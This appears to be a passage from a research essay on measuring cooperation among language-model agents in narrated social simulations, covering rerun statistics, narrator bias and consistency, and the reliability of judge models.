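$$\hat P_i(\mathbf{c}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_i^{(k)}$$

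where $n$ is the number of reruns with that combination. The required number depends on how much the outcomes vary. Suppose that a fisher's total has a standard deviation of 3 lobsters from one rerun to the next, and that the true gain from overfishing is 2. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{n} + \frac{3^2}{n}} = 3\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors. That requires the standard error to be no more than 1, so $n$ must be at least 18. Three fishers with two choices each give eight combinations, so at least 144 reruns are needed in all.

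Eighteen reruns per combination is a bare minimum, because the estimated gain is about as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. The researcher would need about 36 reruns per combination for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If the true gain were 1 lobster instead of 2, these rerun counts would quadruple.

Storms increase the number of reruns needed. If a storm destroys the month's catch in one rerun out of five and nothing else varies, the expected gain from overfishing shrinks to 1 lobster. The standard deviation is 4 for a fisher who lands 10 lobsters and 6 for one who lands 15, because the second loses more in a storm. Detecting the gain at two standard errors then takes 208 reruns per combination.

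The researcher needs far fewer reruns if the program decides the weather. It can then use the same sequence of storms for both of Alice's choices and compare the reruns in pairs, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. In each pair, Alice either gains two lobsters by overfishing or, if there is a storm, loses three. The standard deviation of that difference is only 2, so 16 pairs are enough. Pairing does not work if the narrator invents the weather, because changing Alice's action changes the text that the narrator continues. If the narrator tends to send storms after broken promises, the averages will count the losses from those storms as an effect of overfishing.

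The procedure adapts a method Leibo and colleagues used with video games. To find the payoffs of long courses of behaviour, they drew pairs of trained agents from their cooperative and aggressive groups, had each pair play an episode, and entered the rewards in the corresponding cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled. A game counted as a social dilemma if mutual cooperation was better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than taking turns at exploiting each other, and if the players had at least one of two motives to defect. These motives are greed, when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and fear, when mutual defection gives a higher payoff than being exploited.

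The prisoner's dilemma involves both greed and fear, but other dilemmas involve only one of these motives. In Wolfpack, the second of the two games, agents earn more by capturing prey near each other than by capturing it alone. Depending on the settings, its payoff tables formed either a prisoner's dilemma or a game with only one of the two motives. The distinction would also be useful in the lobster fishery. If Alice earned 19 instead of 22 by overfishing while the others kept to the limit, she would have no reason to break an agreement she trusted them to keep. She might still overfish if she expected the others to do so. Transcripts of overfishing from greed and from distrust could look alike, though a remedy for greed, such as a fine, differs from a remedy for distrust.

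For groups of more than two, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) replaces the two-by-two table with curves like Schelling's, which show the payoff to a cooperator and to a defector for each number of other cooperators. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for learning agents, still uses this definition. If the three fishers are interchangeable, their curves need only the six numbers in the table above.

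### What a rerun leaves open

If a researcher forces Alice to overfish, the action may not fit her character. If her memory contains a sincere plan to keep her word and the program inserts "Alice sets twenty extra traps", the language model may have her confess the next morning and give Bob five lobsters. The average outcome would then reflect both the breach and the apology. Changing her biography to make her greedy would avoid the contradiction, but she might also bargain harder with the lobster dealer, and the researcher could mistake the extra money for a result of the traps.

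Leibo and colleagues did not face quite this problem because they compared whole policies that agents had learned. In a narrated simulation, an agent's action is a random draw from the language model, so the researcher can instead draw Alice's action many times from the same saved state and sort the draws by whether she overfishes. Each draw is then something that this Alice might do. If she overfishes in 5% of draws, finding 18 breaches takes about 360 draws, but the researcher needs to run the narrator only for the draws they want to continue. If she never overfishes, the payoff for overfishing is of little use for describing her, though it may still describe the temptation that someone else would face in her place.

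The other fishers' reactions can also remove the temptation to defect. Suppose that Bob and Carol respond to a breach by refusing to sell Alice bait, and she loses more than the two lobsters she gained. The reruns will then show no temptation to overfish, so under Turner's definition she has no opportunity to defect. If the same is true of Bob and Carol, there is no cooperation either, since cooperation requires keeping to a profile despite such an opportunity. A village that enforces its rules well would have no cooperation to measure. Fixing the others' later behaviour as well would show the temptation without the enforcement, and comparing the two tables would show the enforcement's effect. But in the second table, the neighbours ignore a broken promise, which may be as far out of character as a forced breach.

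Rerunning the episode also doesn't settle which measure to average. By lobster count, overfishing leaves Alice two lobsters better off, but if a judge deducted the equivalent of three lobsters for the trust she lost, she would be one lobster worse off. The result can also depend on the length of the episode. If the damage to the stock lasted for two months instead of one, she would gain five lobsters and lose six. "Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" (2018) calls a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short term, and a run that stops early may record only that short term.

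Finally, somebody has to propose the acts to compare. Leibo and colleagues classify a policy as cooperative if its aggressiveness, such as how often it fires the beam, is below one threshold, and as defecting if it is above another. Policies in between belong to neither group. Researchers studying the lobster fishers would have to decide how to classify one who lands 11. They can use the payoffs to reject a proposed division, for instance because the supposed defectors gain nothing, but they cannot derive the division from the payoffs. Turner suggests applying the same kind of analysis to a chosen profile, such as one in which nobody fires the beam, and classifying departures from it by their payoffs. He acknowledges that the choice of profile remains free. In Alice's case, however, the fishers chose a profile themselves in the Sunday agreement.

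### When the agents recognise the game

Leaving out printed payoffs might also seem to prevent agents from simply repeating what they have read about the prisoner's dilemma. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that many researchers consider such an experiment valid if a different story hides the game. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tried disguising the game with language models from early 2025. Their main experiments used repeated two-player games with numerical penalties. In the disguised version, survivors of a plane crash on an uninhabited island decided whether to hunt together, and the prompt gave the consequences in words, such as "failure to cooperate results in starvation".

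The researchers report that cooperation stayed high after the story was changed, but that the models, when asked about the scenario, identified it as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the models are inclined to cooperate or were drawing on familiar material.

The finding is suggestive, but they give no counts for cooperation or recognition. They also describe the cooperation as in line with their main results, which they had earlier summarised as mostly favouring defection. A model that can name a game when asked may also not have recognised it when it chose.

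The wording also leaves doubt about whether the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma. If an agent that refuses to hunt will starve, hunting is in its own interest, and it has no temptation to stay in camp. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma only if a survivor who stays in camp can eat what the others catch, which the quoted consequence does not specify. The models may have recognised the dilemma from its theme without checking whether it had the right incentives, and the prompt gave no payoffs that would let the researchers check. Rerunning the scenario with fixed choices could show whether an agent benefits from staying in camp.

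Two other results from the same work suggest that recognition is only part of the explanation. In the versions with numbers, the models on average defected more when mutual cooperation brought a heavier penalty, so they responded to the incentives as well as to the type of game. When Buscemi and colleagues gave the agents famous identities, the one playing Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, while the one playing Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. The logic of appropriateness would predict this difference, which makes a forced betrayal by the Gandhi agent an especially poor guide to what that agent would gain.

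Recognition could distort estimated payoffs too. A narrator built on a model trained on accounts of the tragedy of the commons may make the lobster stock collapse because stories about overfishing usually end that way. The resulting payoff table would look like a social dilemma even if nothing else in the simulated fishery created one. One test is to keep the story but change the facts, for example by stating that the stock is so large that catching 15 lobsters per boat does no harm. If the narrator still makes the stock collapse, or Alice still describes her restraint as a sacrifice for the group, the familiar story is overriding the stated facts.

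## How far the narrator itself changes the result

Suppose Alice's village still has lobsters after a year, while a second village, played by a different language model, has none. Some of that difference may come from the narrator rather than from how cooperatively each model fishes, because the narrator determined how full the traps were, whether Bob noticed the extra ones, and whether a threat frightened anybody.

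How much the narrator's influence matters depends on what the simulation is for. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish between evaluationists, who compare AI systems; dramatists, who generate fiction; and simulationists, who model real societies. A dramatist can have the narrator cast one agent as the antagonist and tell it, but not the protagonist, about events still to come. This builds suspense but ruins a measurement, because whichever model plays the antagonist will look like a defector and have the advantage of knowing the future. An evaluationist could accept a narrator that gets lobster biology wrong, provided the error affects every model equally, but a simulationist could not accept the error even then.

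### Getting the consequences wrong

The narrator's most basic job is to work out what follows from an action. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on this with 31 text games written as programs, so the right answer was always known. GPT-4 received the current state of the game and an action, usually with the rules, and had to predict the next state.

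When the state changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. Its accuracy reached 77.1% on the direct effects of an action, but only 49.7% on changes the environment makes by itself. If a player turns on a tap, for example, the running tap is a direct effect, and the cup filling with water is a change the environment makes. Errors were concentrated in cases that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. Predicting how a lobster stock recovers involves both arithmetic and a change in the environment, two of GPT-4's weaknesses. When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change in one step, it also tended to leave out the environment's changes. A narrator with the same tendency might record Alice's catch but leave out the breeding of the remaining lobsters.

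Wang and colleagues calculate that with 59.9% accuracy per step, fewer than 1% of ten-step runs would be right throughout. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every step involves a change and that errors are independent. Four of the researchers also attempted transitions from the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst with direct effects. They got 80% right and GPT-4 got 49%, which shows that the task was feasible, but the choice of games exaggerates the typical gap.

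Newer models do better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, gave several models three examples of transitions from each game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then predicted the next state exactly in 77% of cases in ALFWorld (household tasks) and 73% in SciWorld (science tasks). The examples raised GPT-5's score in SciWorld from 13% to 49%, probably because the test counts a correct answer in the wrong words as an error. Two small models that the researchers trained on recorded games scored more than 98% in both settings.

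Training a narrator works when there is a correct program to learn from, but nobody has recordings of Alice's village. Many of the village's events also have no correct outcome. For example, the narrator can choose whether Bob forgives Alice. Researchers can count only contradictions as errors, such as when the narrator puts the stock at 40 lobsters and then has Alice land 60.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because steps where nothing changes are easier to predict. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes a small model trained on the same games that rivalled GPT-4 overall but still did worse when the state changed. A study of cooperation depends mostly on the steps where the state changes. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee a reliable long run. For example, a wrong stock figure for March becomes the starting point for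 April.

The most direct evidence about Concordia comes from *Doing Things with Words*, which covers 200 short two-character scenes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the event statements, worked out how each event affected the characters, and then rated those effects for coherence with the original scene. Its average ratings were no higher than 2.11 out of 5.

The researchers traced some of the failures to the event statement. In one scene, the narrator's reasoning included a character's belief that somebody had noticed his sister, but the event statement left the belief out, so the effects derived from the statement no longer fitted the scene. In the fishery, the event statement "Alice hauls in her traps" would leave out that Bob was watching and therefore has a reason to retaliate.

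This finding comes from one small model, so it is a warning rather than an error rate for Concordia. GPT-4o-mini rated its own output, and only two people checked the ratings. The researchers found that the model was closer to people at judging coherence than at producing it, so a second call to check each event statement might catch some of these losses.

### Granting whatever an agent attempts

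Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAYADOR* that language models tend to satisfy the player, even if this means changing the fictional world for no good reason. In their example from AI Dungeon, a game narrated by a language model, a player carrying only a pistol and a police badge reached for a bazooka, and the narrator replied that there was none. The player then claimed to take it from the right pocket of the bag, and the narrator said it was there.

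PAYADOR, the system they built in response, keeps inventories and locations in code. When its language model allowed a player to put down a nonexistent bazooka, the program found none in the inventory and left the world unchanged. But in another test, the model let a player into a locked kitchen without a key, and the program recorded the move because the code had no check to stop it.

The opposite error also occurs. In one game in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (2024), the narrator refused to let a player use an item the player had. The narrator also let another player announce how difficult a dice roll should be, which the narrator was supposed to decide.

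These anecdotes don't show how often either error happens. Work by Li and colleagues gives a rough indication. They trained simulators, let agents play inside them, and then replayed the same actions in the real game. In one simulator of TextWorld, a set of text adventures, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every run, but only 69% of those runs succeeded in the real game. The simulator did not get a complete description of the starting state, so it may have invented some of what the agent found. Although nearly a third of the runs failed when replayed, the simulator did not inflate the agent's score much, because GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 97% of runs when it played the real game directly.

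In a social dilemma, a narrator that accepts agents' claims as facts gives an advantage to agents that write their actions as claims. If one agent writes "Alice looks for spare traps in the shed" and another writes "Alice takes the twenty spare traps from the shed", the second gets more lobsters without being greedier or cleverer. Invented resources can even remove the dilemma, since nobody needs to share a stock that grows whenever an agent mentions more of it. These errors are hard to spot in a transcript because, as *MemWM* (2026) describes, a model can write a fluent next state that contains objects that should not be there.

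Some narrators go further and act for the characters. *FIREBALL* (2023) presents a dataset of Dungeons and Dragons games and reports that this was the most common complaint from people who evaluated narrations by models trained on it. One evaluator objected to player characters speaking or acting without the player's say. If the narrator writes "Alice cuts the line and apologises to Bob", an annotator will credit Alice with an apology that the model playing her never attempted. A researcher can catch this by comparing each event statement with the attempted action and discarding any deliberate act that appears only in the event statement.

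### A preference for harmony or for a good story

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, in which a language model umpires a political crisis. The model's instructions include "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" and "Include unexpected consequences." Hogan and Brennen report that bad rulings usually repeated earlier output or departed from the players' plans, often by inventing new ones. They did not measure how often this happened or whether the rulings were accurate.

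In their example, the leaders of two invented countries dispute a province. Each leader is either a dove, who wants to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, who accepts war for a national aim. Out of 20 runs of each combination, armed conflict broke out in 1 with two doves, 4 with one hawk and 14 with two hawks.

Hogan and Brennen take this as evidence that the leaders' personalities affect the outcome, which seems right. But each run had only one move, in which both leaders stated their plans and the umpire wrote what happened over the next year. The 14 wars therefore depend both on what the hawks planned and on what the umpire tends to write as the result of such plans, and war is the expected outcome in a story with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen also warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

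Other evidence suggests that language models tend towards harmony, though it concerns conversations, not narrators. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight language models hold chatroom conversations and compared them with human ones. The models' conversations were more positive and more repetitive, and the topics raised first kept their influence for longer. The people the models invented to take part were also unrepresentative. Farm, forestry and fishery workers and those in elementary occupations, such as labouring, make up about 40% of the world's workforce, but at most 6.4% of any model's characters.

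Bian and colleagues attribute part of the positivity to the human preference data used to train models, which tends to favour cheerful answers. A narrator built on such a model could have the same bias. It might make Bob forgive Alice too easily, so that the village looks more cooperative than its members' actions warrant. This is an inference, because the study did not include a narrator.

The two preferences would push the results in opposite directions, and which is stronger may depend on the instructions. An experimenter could test this by giving the narrator an event with a known probability. If the experimenter states that Bob discovers extra traps on half of all nights, he should discover them in about half of the event statements, whether or not Alice has just made a promise. A higher rate after promises would show that the narrator is biased toward betrayal scenes.

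### Conflicting actions and shared models

Direct tests are hard to find for two other ways a narrator might affect the results. One is the order in which it processes conflicting actions. Suppose Alice and Bob both reach for the last trap. Concordia can process turns one at a time, in which case the first to act may get the trap, or it can collect everyone's actions and resolve them together. Even when actions are resolved together, the narrator receives them as a list, so one person's name comes first. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites earlier work in which a language model's verdict on competing answers could depend on the order in which it saw them. Whether narrators have the same weakness is an open question, but precautions are easy to take. The program can shuffle the list every turn, and the experimenter can replay a sample of conflicts in both orders.

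The narrator and the agents may also run on the same language model. Epstein cites evidence that models prefer text they produced themselves, and that this preference is stronger the better they recognise the text as their own. A narrator might therefore judge the plans of agents built on its own model more plausible and let them succeed more often.

Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If a narrator makes the lobster stock collapse because stories about overfishing usually end that way, an agent built on the same model will probably predict the collapse. The agent will look far-sighted, though it has only guessed what its own model would write. An agent built on a different model, with different and perhaps more accurate assumptions about lobsters, would look reckless. A researcher could detect this by running two models in all four combinations of agent and narrator,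 and checking whether agents do better when the narrator uses the same model.

### Words that carry no new facts

An accurate, impartial narrator can still affect cooperation through its choice of words, because its observations become part of each agent's prompt. The best evidence that wording has a large effect comes from an experiment without a narrator. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and changed details that should not matter. Their main model was GPT-5.2, with 30 runs per condition.

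They first changed the format of the persona, which described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They wrote it as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. When two agents with the same format played each other, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

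Payoffs in games against a program that always cooperates show how this builds up. A player gets 3 for cooperating with it and 5 for defecting, so two players' average payoffs can differ by at most 2. Agents with the table earned 2.00 more per round than agents with the prose. To within rounding, then, agents with the table always defected and agents with the prose always cooperated. Agents with the list earned 1.46 less than those with the table, so they must have cooperated about 73% of the time. Against this unchanging partner, the list therefore reduced cooperation by 27 points compared with the prose. When agents played copies of themselves, the reduction grew to 76 points, presumably because each defection provoked others.

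The second change was to the description of the game. With the payoffs held fixed, instructions in moral terms made agents cooperate more than instructions in the language of game theory or risk. The third change, to the format in which agents saw the history of play, had little effect. Most of the changes in the cooperation rate were smaller than 10 percentage points.

In the fishery, the narrator could report Alice's extra traps as "Alice sets twenty traps above the limit" or as "Alice betrays her neighbours and sets twenty traps above the limit". Both give Bob the same facts, but the second adds a moral framing, and a narrator that tends to use such wording would add one every month. Ye and colleagues did not test this, and a sentence in an observation may have less influence than the instructions for a whole game. Their results give a reason to test it separately for each model, since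 the same wording may have no effect on one model and a large effect on another.

### Replaying the same actions through several narrators

All of these routes can be tested by keeping what the agents attempt fixed, giving it to several narrators, and checking whether the results change. Epstein has come closest to doing this, in an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It uses a written exercise about the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and replays 378 scripted actions from nine games. For each action, the umpire sets the number a die roll must reach, and the roll is the same in every replay, so any change in the outcome must come from the umpire.

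In one case, a player claims that an action has a 60% chance of success, and the die shows 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty is 9 and the roll gets a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro is free to rule as it likes, it sets the difficulty at 12 and adds no bonus, so the same action fails.

Epstein compared umpires that could adjust the rulebook's number with umpires that set the number themselves. He also ran the same umpire again, to find out how often it disagreed with its own earlier rulings:

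| Change of umpire | Outcomes changed, adjusting the rulebook | Outcomes changed, ruling freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| One model swapped for the other | 7.7% | 17.5% |

When the umpire ruled freely, replacing the model changed barely more outcomes than rerunning the same model. Anchoring the umpire to a rule made it much more consistent. Under either method, replacing the model accounts for about 3 percentage points after allowing for the variation between reruns, and nine games are too few to be sure that the effect isn't zero. The gain in consistency supports keeping important variables in code, but a consistent ruling can still be a bad one, and the study had no correct answers to compare the rulings with.

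The average success rate hid most of the changes in individual outcomes. Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded, and under a panel of four models, 279 did. But the panel reversed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

Whether such reversals affect a conclusion depends partly on how many rulings it rests on. In the exercise, one event depended on 190 rulings and occurred in all nine games under every umpire, except in one repeat run, where it occurred in eight. Another event depended on 15 rulings. It occurred in six games under the rulebook and up to nine under other umpires, and the count changed in every repeat run by the same umpire. A claim that Alice's village collapsed after hundreds of small catches is therefore safer than a claim that trust broke down because Bob happened to look out of his window.

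Epstein's actions came from a fixed script, so he could not find out whether some umpires suit some agents better than others. To learn that, a researcher has to vary the agents too:

1. Save a set of situations, and record what each agent attempts in each of them.
2. Give every attempt to every narrator, several times, with the same background facts.
3. Score all the resulting events with one rule that does not depend on the narrator.
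4. Average the scores for each pairing of agent and narrator, and split the variation into its sources.

If $Y_{ank}$ is the score of agent $a$ with narrator $n$ in replay $k$, then

$$Y_{ank} = \mu + \alpha_a + \nu_n + (\alpha\nu)_{an} + \varepsilon_{ank}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is how far the agent's average lies above or below it, and $\nu_n$ is the same for the narrator. The interaction, $(\alpha\nu)_{an}$, is the effect specific to that pairing, and $\varepsilon_{ank}$ is the variation between replays. With only one replay of each pairing, the interaction can't be separated from the variation between replays.

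Take two invented agents. The careful one asks whether it may do something, and the bold one writes as though it had already succeeded. Their scores run from 0 to 100, and there are two possible sets of results:

| Agent | No interaction: strict narrator | No interaction: generous narrator | Interaction: strict narrator | Interaction: generous narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 58 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
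| Bold | 54 | 62 | 48 | 68 |

Both sets have the same averages: 62 for the careful agent, 58 for the bold one, 56 with the strict narrator and 64 with the generous one. The agents' averages are 2 points from the overall average of 60, and the narrators' are 4 points from it. In the first set, these distances account for all the variance between the pairings. Their squares are 4 and 16, so the agents account for 20% of that variance and the narrators for 80%.

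In the second set, each pairing also differs by 6 points from what the averages predict. The squared effects are 4 for the agents, 16 for the narrators and 36 for the interaction, so they account for 7%, 29% and 64% of the variance. The generous narrator treats the bold agent's claims as true. The careful agent does slightly worse with this narrator, perhaps because the background agents also get what they claim.

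The test need not be expensive. The careful agent leads by 16 points with the strict narrator and trails by 8 with the generous one, a difference of 24. If single replays have a standard deviation of 20 points, then 25 replays of each pairing give that difference a standard error of

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{20^2}{25}} = 8$$

The interaction would be three times its standard error after 100 replays, each of which covers a single event and not a whole game.

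When the actions are fixed, the agents cannot react to the narrator's rulings. If one narrator sinks Alice's boat in the second month, her recorded plan to go fishing in the third makes no sense. Resetting the world to the saved situation before each action avoids this problem but leaves out the narrator's effect on later choices. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a text simulator should be judged by whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. Researchers can study these decisions in a second stage by showing each agent the different narrators' event statements and sampling what it does next. They can also run complete games with each narrator, which captures the total effect but makes it hard to tell which ruling caused it.

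### When the same narrator for everyone is fair

Contest organizers could reasonably reply that if every agent faces the same narrator, as entries to the Concordia Contest presumably did, the ranking remains fair because the narrator's faults affect them all. Students who sit the same exam can likewise be compared even if the examiner is harsh.

The first set of invented results shows when this is right. The narrators account for 80% of the variance, but the careful agent leads by 4 points with either of them. An evaluationist could therefore use either narrator for every agent and rank them correctly. A simulationist would still have a problem, because the score depends on which narrator is used.

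In the second set, using a single narrator does not help the evaluator either. The careful agent wins by 16 points with the strict narrator and loses by 8 with the generous one, so the choice of narrator decides the winner. A single narrator gives every entrant the same conditions, but they favor one style of writing. Running more games with that narrator would only make the evaluator more certain of a result that another narrator would reverse.

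Something like this happened in SciWorld when Li and colleagues let agents play complete games inside two simulators. The simulators were built on different language models but trained on the same kind of data, and each predicted single steps with about 98.6% accuracy. Here are the success rates of two of the seven agents:

| Agent | Simulator built on Qwen2.5 | Simulator built on Llama 3.1 | Real environment |
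|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 50.0% | 52.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 58.0% | 56.0% |

GPT-4-turbo led the other agent by more than 10 points in the first simulator, but trailed it by nearly 6 in the second and by 19 in the real environment. Someone who used only the first simulator would have picked the wrong agent, even though both were tested in the same simulator.

These two agents show the clearest reversal among the seven, so the problem is usually smaller than they suggest. Across all seven agents and both simulators, about 93% of the variance in success rates is attributable to the agents, 2% to the simulators and 5% to the interaction between them, which includes chance variation. The agents ranged from GPT-4o-mini, which rarely succeeded, to GPT-5, which came first in both simulators and in reality. A small interaction does not change the order of agents that far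 apart, but it can easily reverse the order of agents with similar success rates, and people most need a benchmark for those comparisons.

Alice's village has no real environment like SciWorld's that researchers could use to check which simulator was closer to the truth. Researchers can instead rank the agents under several narrators and claim only the differences that hold under all of them. Averaging the scores across narrators gives weaker evidence, because the result depends on how much weight each narrator gets. In the second set of invented results, the careful agent's 4-point lead depends on weighting the strict and generous narrators equally.

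## Whether annotators detect cooperation or only cooperative language

Even after replaying a study under several narrators, a researcher has to decide which acts in the transcripts were cooperative. Suppose Alice thanks her neighbours for an honest talk, says how much the agreement means to her, and then lands 15 lobsters. Bob mutters "ten, same as last month" and lands 10. An annotator who checks the landings will label Bob the cooperator, but one who goes by general impression may choose Alice.

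Mistaking cooperative language for cooperation would matter less if all agents spoke in the same way, but a prompt alone can change how they speak. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue real meetings and debates one turn at a time, and a judge model rated the results for collaborativeness from 1 to 10. With an ordinary prompt, the average was 8.6. When the prompt listed ten kinds of difficult behaviour and asked for them as often as they had occurred earlier in the conversation, the average fell to 1.3. The participants could only talk, so the whole difference lay in what they said.

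### Specific facts and overall impressions

Judge models do well when the question has a definite answer in the text. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places three to five agents in workplace scenarios where each agent holds facts that the others need and secrets that it must keep. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives a list of every fact, who holds it and who may hear it. It then answers narrow questions, such as whether an agent passed on a certain fact or asked the right colleague for another. Its instructions count a fact as revealed only if the agent states its content, so suggesting a discussion of an early termination clause doesn't count, but stating the penalty does.

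Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions in 30 transcripts and marked each as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They found 94.7% of the decisions correct, and agreed with each other on 95.8%. The judge's accuracy varied with the question:

| What the judge decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent shared what it should and withheld what it should | 99.1% |
| Whether it asked the right colleague for what it needed | 92.9% |
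| When it learned each fact | 92.7% |
| Whether anyone leaked a secret | 82.1% |

Chance agreement explains only part of the judge's 92.9% accuracy. In the full benchmark, the three models in the checked sample properly requested only about 23% of the facts they needed, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.8 if the judge and the annotators said "yes" equally often.

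The check probably favoured the judge, though, because the annotators evaluated its answers instead of writing their own, and people find it easier to accept a plausible answer than to notice what it overlooks. This matters most for leaks. The judge lists the leaks it found, and someone checking that list will catch false alarms but may not notice a missing leak. YS and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on leaks to false alarms in which the judge reacted to the mention of a topic, even though its instructions warned against this.

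Kamoi and colleagues tested overall impressions by having five doctoral students rate 54 conversations for collaborativeness. The students used the same instructions as the judge and did not know which conversations came from people. The researchers compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.177 for Claude Opus 4, which is too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, to 0.586 for OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, an individual annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.441 with the mean of the other four annotators' ratings.

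Comparing the 95% accuracy with the rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.59 does not show that judges are reliable on facts and unreliable on impressions. The two studies used different judges and texts, and accuracy and rank correlation are on different scales. The students also gave their own ratings, whereas the researchers on SOTOPIA-TOM marked answers that the judge had already given.

The work of Kamoi and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because five annotators also marked individual turns in 36 conversations for ten specific behaviours. Five of these behaviours count as uncollaborative: persistent disagreement, interruption, going off topic, evading a question, and leaving one's intent unclear. For each of the five, the number of turns that Claude Opus 4 flagged per conversation correlated with the human counts at between 0.53 and 0.79, far above its correlation of 0.18 for overall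 collaborativeness. For o4-mini, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 overall. Specific questions therefore greatly improved Claude Opus 4's agreement with the annotators but did not consistently improve o4-mini's. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge model agreed with three annotators about collusion in 36 transcripts. Agreement was highest for the simplest rubric, at 0.669 on a rank measure, against 0.371 and 0.416 for two more elaborate ones.

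### The same turns counted by different judges

A study of cooperation usually needs a rate, such as the share of agreements that agents keep. A judge can rank conversations well and still count badly. These are the numbers of turns in which each rater found uncollaborative behaviour, from the same 1,080 turns:

| Rater | Persistent disagreement | Interruption | Off topic | Evading a question | Unclear intent | Total |
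|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 4.4 | 33.4 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 9.8 | 76 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 12 | 15 | 38 | 42 | 109 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.1 High | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32 | 22 | 29 | 43 | 23 | 149 |

The four judges' totals differ by a factor of five. A researcher who used GPT-5.1 Instant would describe the speakers in the same conversations as much easier to work with than a researcher who used Claude Opus 4 would.

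A reasonable total can also hide large errors in opposite directions. o4-mini flagged about four times as many turns for unclear intent as the average annotator, but only about a third as many interruptions. Its correlation with human annotators on unclear intent was still 0.672, because it tended to flag more turns in conversations where they also flagged more.

Overall scores can hide differences too. Kamoi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of real meetings and debates. When it generated one turn at a time, its conversations averaged 5.7 for collaborativeness, the same as the human ones. But when o4-mini labelled individual turns, it found an average of 3.9 uncollaborative behaviours in 30 turns of the human conversations and 2.0 in the model's. It also found needless repetition five times as often in the model's conversations. Perhaps the repetition lowered the overall score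 and offset the better conduct, but we can't tell from that score alone.

### How errors can create a difference

To see how a judge's mistakes affect a conclusion, we can divide them into two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of truly cooperative acts that the judge labels as cooperative. Specificity is the share of uncooperative acts that it labels as uncooperative. If $p$ is the true rate of cooperation and $q$ is the rate that the judge reports, then

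$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

The first term counts the cooperative acts that the judge recognises, and the second counts the defections that it mistakes for cooperation.

Suppose a researcher compares blunt agents with polite ones, and both groups really cooperate half the time. The judge recognises cooperation equally well in both groups, but good manners fool it more often when an agent defects:

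| | Blunt agents | Polite agents |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of cooperation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cooperation labelled as cooperation | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Defection labelled as cooperation | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rate the judge reports | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the judge's labels, polite agents cooperate 10 percentage points more often, but the whole difference comes from labeling errors. More data makes the false conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 independent acts in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the result is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The usual validation figure also does little to reveal the problem. The judge correctly labels 90% of the acts in one group and 80% in the other, so a paper could report 85% accuracy overall.

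Errors that affect both groups equally are less serious because they shrink a real difference without creating a false one. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in each group, a true difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 16. Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. With the specificities in the table, polite agents that cooperate a third of the time would have the same reported rate, 0.50, as blunt agents that cooperate half the time.

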